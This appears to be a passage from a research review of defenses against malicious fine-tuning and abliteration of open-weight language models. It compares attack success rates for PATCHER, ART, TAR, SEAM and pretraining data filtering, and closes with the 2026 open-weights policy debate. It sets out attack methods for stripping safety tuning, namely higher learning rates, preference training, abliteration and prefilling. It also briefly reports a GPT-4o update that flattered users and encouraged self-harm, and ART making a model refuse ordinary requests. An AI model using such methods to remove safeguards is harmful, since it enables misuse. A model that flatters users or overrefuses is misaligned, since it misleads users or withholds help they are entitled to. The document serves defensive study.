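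The later experiment suggests that most of the increase in harmfulness doesn't require the joint objective. Harm-only training raised the harmfulness score in all 72 runs, including those with CTRAP and Vaccine. The two versions used different measures of harmfulness, so their increases aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker can often get past these defenses by training longer on the same kind of data, without considering capability.

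A joint objective might still help preserve capability in the runs where harmfulness rose only as the model deteriorated, and especially against self-destruction. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on SEAM by adding ordinary data to the attacker's objective. As they gave that data more weight, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The undefended model's harmfulness stayed above 65%, so SEAM withstood this attack.

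However, both of SEAM's scores moved in the attacker's favor, and Wang and colleagues tested weights only up to a value much lower than the equal weighting Zloczower and colleagues used. In the first version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues say their attack covers SEAM, but they report no test of it there. A matched comparison of harm-only and joint training on CTRAP and SEAM, with capability measured throughout, would be more conclusive than either team's existing results.

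### How far the results extend

The experiment covers six of the fifteen defenses. Tiansheng Huang is an author of three of them, Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, so the selection may be less varied than six unrelated defenses would be. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the attacks used LoRA. Because the defenses share templates, the other nine may have the same weakness, but SEAM's results show that two defenses with the same template can behave very differently.

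All the harmful training data came from BeaverTails. Using one dataset makes the defenses easier to compare, but other data might teach a model more or trigger a self-destruction defense more strongly. The choice probably favors the defenses, since several of them also train on BeaverTails. The worst-case StrongREJECT scores in TamperBench were much higher, so a determined attacker could score higher than 0.528.

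One could also object that the developers in these tests made little effort. According to the first version of the paper, training most of the defenses took between 6 and 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a typical attack took about an hour. A company releasing a major model could use thousands of times as much computing on its defense. Zloczower and colleagues answer that the developer has to stop at some point and the attacker can then decide how much longer to train. That is true, but many attackers would give up if more defensive training could lengthen an attack from an hour to several months. Nobody has shown that more training would improve these defenses that much.

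Three epochs on 9,000 examples is still little training for an attacker who has the weights, which makes the failure of the defenses that broke more worrying. VAA's score on Zephyr stayed at or below 0.069 throughout, but another three epochs might change that.

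## Defenses tested by their authors against informed attackers

Outside teams found most of the attacks that broke the alignment-stage defenses described so far. For two defenses published in 2026, the designers did some of this testing themselves. PATCHER, published in June, trains a model against longer simulated attacks than Booster or TAR do, and its designers then tested it against four kinds of adaptive attack. Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), published in May, grew out of a demonstration that attackers can often bypass such defenses without any fine-tuning.

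### PATCHER: reusing a long simulated attack

PATCHER's training alternates between attack and defense. In the attack stage, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records how much each weight changes. These changes form the attack vector, δ. In the defense stage, the developer trains the original weights, θ, to minimize

(1 − α)A(θ) + αA(θ + δ)

where A is again the alignment loss. By default α is 0.5, so the model as released and the model after the simulated attack count equally.

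TAR runs new simulated attacks for every update, so long attacks require a lot of compute. PATCHER runs a 300-step attack, uses the resulting attack vector for 1,000 updates, and repeats this cycle 15 times, for a total of 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million steps. PATCHER's training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, slightly less time than TAR's.

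The model changes during those 1,000 updates, so the old attack vector gradually stops matching what a real attack would do. Using each vector for only 500 updates lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 18.2% to 11.0%. The main results therefore come from a version of the defense that needs less compute but is less effective than the best one tested.

The length of the simulated attack matters too. Simulations of 50 steps gave no robust protection, and results improved quickly up to 300 steps but little beyond that. PATCHER's designers prove that, for small learning rates, the relative error in the defense's training signal is at most about

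η(M₁T + M₂G(T − S))

η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps in the real attack and S the number in the simulated one. M₁ and M₂ limit how sharply the harmful and safety losses can curve, and G limits the ratio between their gradients. Longer simulations shrink the second term but not the first, which grows as the attacker trains longer. The bound also grows with the learning rate. It concerns the accuracy of the training signal and doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed.

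### Results by harmful share and length

In the standard test, the attacker fine-tunes all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school math problems. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 46.0% |

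PATCHER helped on every model, but the protected Llama model still fulfilled almost half of the requests. Vaccine, Booster and TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on the smallest model.

The team also varied the harmful share. Averaged over the shares tested, PATCHER's attack success rates on the three sets of requests were 59%, 44% and 48% lower than with ordinary safety training. The benefit was clearest at shares between 5% and 50%. When the team varied the number of training steps instead, the average reductions were 51%, 41% and 44%, and the gap stayed about the same as training got longer.

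This is encouraging, but those longer runs repeated a dataset of fixed size, and PATCHER's protection weakened when the attacker had more examples. In the standard test, the model sees about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats. Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000 against the six defenses they tested.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. The main results count a response as harmful only if Qwen3-Max, a language model, gives it the highest of five scores. When four other language models judged the responses from the smallest model, average attack success rates were 14–22% with ordinary safety training and 10–17% with PATCHER. PATCHER's rate was lower under all four judges, but only by about a quarter, compared with 59% under Qwen3-Max. Under one of the four, the difference was no larger than the standard deviation between PATCHER's runs.

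### Four kinds of adaptive attack

PATCHER's designers then assumed that the attacker knew about the defense, and varied the training settings, objective, data order and fine-tuning method. The table again gives average attack success rates. Where the team tried several versions of a change, the table shows only the one most effective against PATCHER, except for the objective, where it shows all four.

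| Category | Attacker's change | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | General instructions instead of mathematics as the harmless data | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Settings | Larger batches | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Settings | Higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Settings | Different optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Settings | Different learning-rate schedule | 39.8% | 28.0% |
| Objective | Briefly training refusals away first | 21.3% | 28.1% |
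| Objective | Training refusals away for longer first | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| Objective | Preference training first, version 1 | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Objective | Preference training first, version 2 | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Order | Harmless data first, harmful data last | 44.5% | 30.8% |
| Order | Harmful data first, harmless data last | 30.2% | 21.9% |
| Method | LoRA, standard learning rate | 8.9% | 10.3% |
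| Method | LoRA, higher learning rate | 73.9% | 63.3% |

A higher learning rate did the most damage, raising PATCHER's rate to about three times its standard level, a weakness the designers acknowledge. Replacing mathematics with general instructions in the harmless data doubled PATCHER's rate, even though the harmful share stayed the same, and nearly eliminated its advantage over ordinary safety training. The designers suggest that general instructions resemble harmful examples more closely and so interfere more with what the defense taught the model, but they didn't test this explanation.

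PATCHER's advantage disappeared when the attacker switched to preference training. Over the four versions, the average rate was 36.2% with PATCHER and 36.3% with ordinary safety training. The simulated attacks all train the model to imitate harmful answers, whereas preference training also makes refusals less likely. During preference training, the PATCHER model's refusals became much less likely after about 500 steps.

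The LoRA attack at the standard learning rate barely worked on either the PATCHER model or the model with ordinary safety training, so it provides little evidence that PATCHER helps.

These tests are more varied than those most designers run on their own defenses, but the team mostly changed one thing at a time. An attacker could combine preference training with a higher learning rate and general instructions, or run an automatic search like TamperBench's. The team also didn't test disguised harmful data, reinforcement learning or abliteration. The main experiments used five random seeds, but the tables of adaptive attacks don't show the spread between runs. The code is public, though no outside team appears to have repeated the tests.

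### Two attacks without fine-tuning

Every attack in that table trains the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs training at all. Since models learn harmful knowledge in pre-training, the attacker may only have to stop the model from refusing.

They tried abliteration and prefilling, which both take little compute. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal signal behind its refusals, and prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that the same refusal signal works across languages, so abliteration isn't limited to English.

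Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, prefilling | BeaverTails, abliteration | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, prefilling | AdvBench, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 13% | 20% | 85% | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 0% | 7% | 96% |
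| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 4% | 13% | 62% |

According to the paper's summary, the two methods raised attack success on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Abliteration accounts for most of the increase. Prefilling alone had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models, although it raised the rate for a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%. TAR is an exception to the "below 10%" figure, because it started at 29% on a third set of requests, HarmBench. The paper also gives two different figures for TAR after abliteration on that set, 33% and 77%, so TAR's resistance is uncertain.

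The edit had little effect on capability. SEAM's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, and TAR's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Before the edit, TAR already scored about 20 points below the original model, so damage to the model may explain some of its resistance, as in TamperBench.

The way Kuo and colleagues count successes favors the attacker. They made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as fulfilled if any version answered it. This also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, and the errors were independent, 96 attempts would produce at least one false success for 62% of requests:

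1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.62

Having many attempts can't explain the whole result. A single version, chosen using separate prompts, succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests against SEAM. Against TAR it succeeded on only 6% and 30%, so the TAR figures depend much more on having many attempts.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

ART adds abliteration to the developer's training. It first finds the edit, among those it tries, that makes harmful answers most likely. Let θ′ be the weights after that edit, H(θ′) the edited model's loss on harmful answers and A(θ) the unedited model's loss on acceptable ones. The developer then minimizes

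−log H(θ′) + 2A(θ)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely after abliteration, and the second preserves ordinary behavior. ART uses the same gradient approximation as TAR but needs little compute. On Gemma 3 1B, training took 200 steps, with a new search for the most damaging edit every 10 steps.

| Gemma 3 1B | Abliteration, without ART | Abliteration, with ART | Both attacks, without ART | Both attacks, with ART | Harmless requests refused, without ART | Harmless requests refused, with ART |
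|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defense | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% | 13.5% | 5% |

ART on its own roughly halved the success of abliteration, but the attacker still got answers to about half the requests. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, a serious drawback for ordinary users. With TAR, the model instead refused fewer harmless requests, and the quality of its ordinary answers improved slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced abliteration's success from 99% to 65%.

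In these tests, the attacker used the same kind of abliteration that ART trained against, sometimes with prefilling. An attacker who knew about ART could estimate or remove the refusal signal in another way.

### An outside test of ART

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *INSEP*. They trained eight models with ART, with three runs each, and attacked the resulting models with prefilling, standard abliteration and three variants. The table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen2.5 7B.

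| Attack | Undefended | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Standard abliteration | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Variant that removes the same signal differently | 0.576 | 0.374 |
| Variant that searches automatically for the best edit | 0.847 | 0.598 |
| Variant that suppresses several signals | 0.197 | 0.321 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.302 |

ART worked very well against the standard attack and moderately well against two variants. The other two attacks did more harm to the ART model than to the undefended one. The prefilling result conflicts with Kuo and colleagues' own test, in which ART lowered prefilling's success on Gemma from 20% to 5%. The two teams used different models and different opening words, and either difference could explain the conflict.

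Results also varied between models. On Llama 3.2 1B, ART kept harmfulness at 0.049 against the most damaging kind of abliteration, compared with 0.832 without a defense. But its combined score on that model, which also counts the quality of ordinary answers, was only 0.602 out of 1. As an example of ART's evasiveness, Brugere and colleagues quote its reply to a harmless question about writing headlines, in which it only asks what the user means. On two of the eight models, ART's combined score was lower than the undefended model's.

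Brugere and colleagues tested ART as a rival to their own defense, INSEP, which had the highest average score. They ran ART at its published settings, although they found in their own search that tuning improved most of the defenses they tuned. They also tested ART alone, whereas Kuo and colleagues meant it to be added to other defenses. Tuning might improve ART, but the settings would have to explain why untuned ART helps so much against one attack and backfires against another.

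### Attacks outside the training set

Both defenses add an attack to the developer's training, and both also protect against some other attacks. An attack's similarity to the one used in training is a poor predictor of whether the defense will work against it.

PATCHER's 300-step simulations protected against real attacks of 2,000 steps. They also helped against three prompt attacks that involve no training, which succeeded 15.0%, 1.5% and 53.5% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 53.5%, 12.0% and 95.5% against ordinary safety training. But the PATCHER model fulfilled 57.3% of requests in one test set after fine-tuning on a different collection of harmful examples, an attack closer to the simulated ones than the prompt attacks were. ART's protection was similarly uneven across variants of abliteration.

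ART gives no protection against fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, malicious fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time without ART and 76.8% with it. Brugere and colleagues found slightly more harm with ART than without after 100 steps of fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, and INSEP didn't help either. Kuo and colleagues had more success combining TAR with ART, which reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and of abliteration to 67%, probably because each defense was trained against one of the two attacks.

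PATCHER's designers propose simulating attacks with more learning rates and several objectives. The idea is reasonable, since Tamirisa and colleagues repaired one of TAR's weaknesses this way, but nobody has tested it on PATCHER. Each addition increases the compute needed for training, and the attacker can still look for something the developer left out. A later defense against abliteration, which plants a decoy signal for the attacker to remove in place of the real one, had this problem. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), attack success returned to 65% when the attacker estimated the signal again on the defended model.

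Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge, not just suppressing it. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't test it, since every model they attacked had learned that knowledge during pre-training.

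## What the results mean for open-weight releases

The developer of an open-weight model chooses its built-in defenses once, before release. Attackers can work on the model for as long as copies exist, using methods that nobody had thought of when the developer tested it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show how little a developer can do after releasing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Taking down the official copy would have made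 the model harder to find but left every existing copy working. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but users can switch them off.

### Examples and steps

Casper and colleagues also reviewed how long defenses last. Papers that propose a defense often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, the most durable ones the review found lasted several hundred training steps.

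The gap between 10,000 examples and 300 steps is smaller than it looks, because a step usually uses several examples. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples. A defense's designers could therefore find that it resists 10,000 examples, another team could find that it fails after about 300 steps, and both could be right about how much training it withstood.

Still, several hundred steps is about how long TAR lasted. SEAM's 50,000 steps would far exceed that, but only its designers have reported such a result. Casper and colleagues add that longer-lasting defenses tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

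They also doubt that more steps would help much. An attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that somebody else has altered instead of attacking one themselves. In May 2026, the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News) found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at a counterterrorism center in Nebraska say abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

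The Financial Times investigated the same trend that month. In its article, reprinted by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reporters describe removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The developer of one program for removing safeguards said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

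These figures show that altered models are easy to get, but they don't measure how much harm the models do. The download count comes from someone who has a reason to want a high number, and one person can download many models. The 6,000 listings may also include many versions of the same few models. People run these models on their own computers, so evidence about their use is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News mentions pornography, a would-be phone scammer and a claim in an extremist chat room, but also cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

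Because attackers can share altered models, a defense has to deter the most determined attacker who is willing to share, rather than the typical one. For example, if a defense raised the cost of a successful attack from $20 to $20,000, very few individuals would pay that much. But if one group paid and uploaded the result, everyone else could have it for free. Hosting platforms can restrict access to models that people have altered for harmful purposes, which makes the models harder to find, though copies can still circulate elsewhere.

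### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer who expects attackers to remove a model's safeguards can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but too little money to train a comparable model from scratch.

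The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks. This confirmed that the model's safety training would not stop a competent attacker. The team then tried to make other versions as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and tasks while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

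They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model with jailbreaks.

- **Biology:** The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average.
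- **Cybersecurity:** Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

The cybersecurity training probably did little because the original model had no refusals to remove on these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The team also tried training on successful solutions from another model and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

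According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model didn't reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't apply malicious fine-tuning to those three models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could do with them.

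This approach has a big advantage over the defenses in earlier sections. If the fully altered model is safe enough to publish, the developer doesn't need to show that any safeguard will hold. But the test can't make a dangerous model safe. A developer whose altered model is too capable must find a defense that works, keep the weights private or accept the risk.

### What a test in 2025 can't settle

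A low score after malicious fine-tuning depends on how well the testers attacked, as does a failed attack on a defense. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own training methods, which should make their attack stronger than most. But they acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their model worked with simple tools, and that they didn't train it further on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. Better software for directing the model through long tasks might have raised its scores. Most of the biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack, and some of the cybersecurity results were very noisy.

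OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, and its own staff designed most of the test. Both are reasons to want outside replication, but Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported a pre-release adversarial fine-tuning test.

The test also compares gpt-oss with the models available in mid-2025. By July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Stronger alternatives make gpt-oss less attractive to attackers, so the risk it adds has probably shrunk. But attackers may now be able to do more with gpt-oss itself, since they can apply better training methods and tools to the old weights.

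Comparing each release only with existing open models can also let the total risk gradually increase. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and experts consider 60 unacceptable. If each new release scores three points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. They expect even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and that releasing them safely will probably take new methods, including ways to prevent fine-tuning for particular tasks.

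### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

A developer can also try to leave a model with no dangerous knowledge for attackers to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. First, a program kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list. A small language model, trained on examples labeled by experts, then classified the rest. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final phase.

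The usual test is the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, although random guessing should give 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also wrote a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

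The team then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as an ordinary model with defenses added after pre-training. Those defenses were circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful text, and a variant of it. The team left out TAR because it took a lot of compute to run and had done badly in earlier tests.

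Training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Qi and colleagues used a similar test to show that RepNoise and TAR mostly hid the model's knowledge, so this result is good evidence that filtering works differently.

The attack budget was large for this field but small in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used to train the models originally. One attack took about 17 hours on two data-center processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. An attacker could afford to train on more text. Collecting enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the training, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would be a serious obstacle.

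### The cost and limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on MMLU questions outside biology or on three tests of common sense and reading. However, they designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little, so it also discarded many harmless documents. Their models were too weak to show how much this would matter to a professional biologist. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and didn't try to compete with the best models of that size. A larger model might also piece together some of the missing knowledge from related text, and experiments at this scale can't rule that out.

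A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well on the team's 1,000 questions about biological threats, each of which came with a scientific abstract containing the answer.

| Threat | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Held up much longer | Failed early |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No effect on hazardous knowledge | Failed quickly |
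| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning, then answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Combining the two defenses protects against the first three threats better than either does alone, but no combination the team tested withstood the last one. An attacker with the weights could easily combine fine-tuning with a web search.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right document can also read it themselves, so a model that needs the document may not help them much. This argument seems right for a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, where someone has to know what to search for and how to connect the results. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

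Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work when a harmful ability depends on a whole field of technical knowledge that most users don't need. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it doesn't give lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. These behaviors require little special knowledge, so fine-tuning can teach them quickly. Hacking is a difficult case because attacking a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as defending it.

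OpenAI's results with gpt-oss look less encouraging than those in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pre-training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained without halving those datasets. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

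The two results may be compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged, while cutting a dataset in half leaves the model plenty of text to learn from. OpenAI has published too little about its filter to settle the question. Developers can infer little about what a model knows from a description of its training data as "filtered", and the altered model still needs testing.

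### Releasing in stages

Some of the asymmetry between developer and attacker comes from publishing everything at once. Casper and colleagues discuss giving a small group access first, or offering the model through an API before publishing the weights. The developer can then see how people misuse the model, improve the safeguards and cancel the release if necessary. A fine-tuning service could be one of these stages. A developer that wants to learn what people would do with the weights has reason not to screen their fine-tuning data, which gives attackers less reason to disguise it.

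A trial period without any apparent attacks wouldn't prove that a model is safe to publish, because a serious attacker could wait for the weights to be released. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and publish only the rest, but this makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

### The dispute over open weights

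The policy debate intensified in July 2026, just after Kimi K3 appeared. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese developers it accused of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On July 24, a group of technology companies responded with an open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories a few days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

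The companies argue that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without paying for a leading closed model or depending on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control a model after release and altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to expand access to computing and avoid premature restrictions.

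Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because a ban on legitimate businesses is unlikely to cover criminals and terrorists. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against large-scale distillation.

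Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Both sides of the debate over open-weight models have money at stake. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build their own models, and that Amodei's proposals favor companies that already have a lot of computing power. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

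The research on fine-tuning defenses supports part of each position. Outside teams could find the flaws in RepNoise, TAR and later defenses because they had the weights and the code, which is the benefit of openness that the letter describes. But finding a flaw doesn't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Users of open-source software can install a fix and have good reason to, whereas someone using a model for harm has no reason to install a safer version.

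The evidence also makes it hard to justify publishing a dangerous model on the grounds that it refuses harmful requests. This favors testing models before release, as Amodei proposes, but the tests should include versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI's did. His statement doesn't mention testing altered versions, or say how capable a model would have to be before testing became mandatory or what result should prevent its release. The letter instead supports protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A developer can wait for evidence of harm before withdrawing a closed model, but with open weights that evidence may come too late to act on. Supporters of openness can reply that tests like OpenAI's are noisy, and that blocking a useful model over a harm that never happens would deprive people of its benefits.

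People who reject testing requirements may still care about risk. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing an extreme concentration of power (quoted in an MIT Technology Review article summarized by *Media Monitor*, 2026). Someone who fears that outcome more than misuse could reasonably accept models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

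The same article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic called GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so defenders have little time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. An American testing requirement wouldn't apply to a model that a Chinese company publishes in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.
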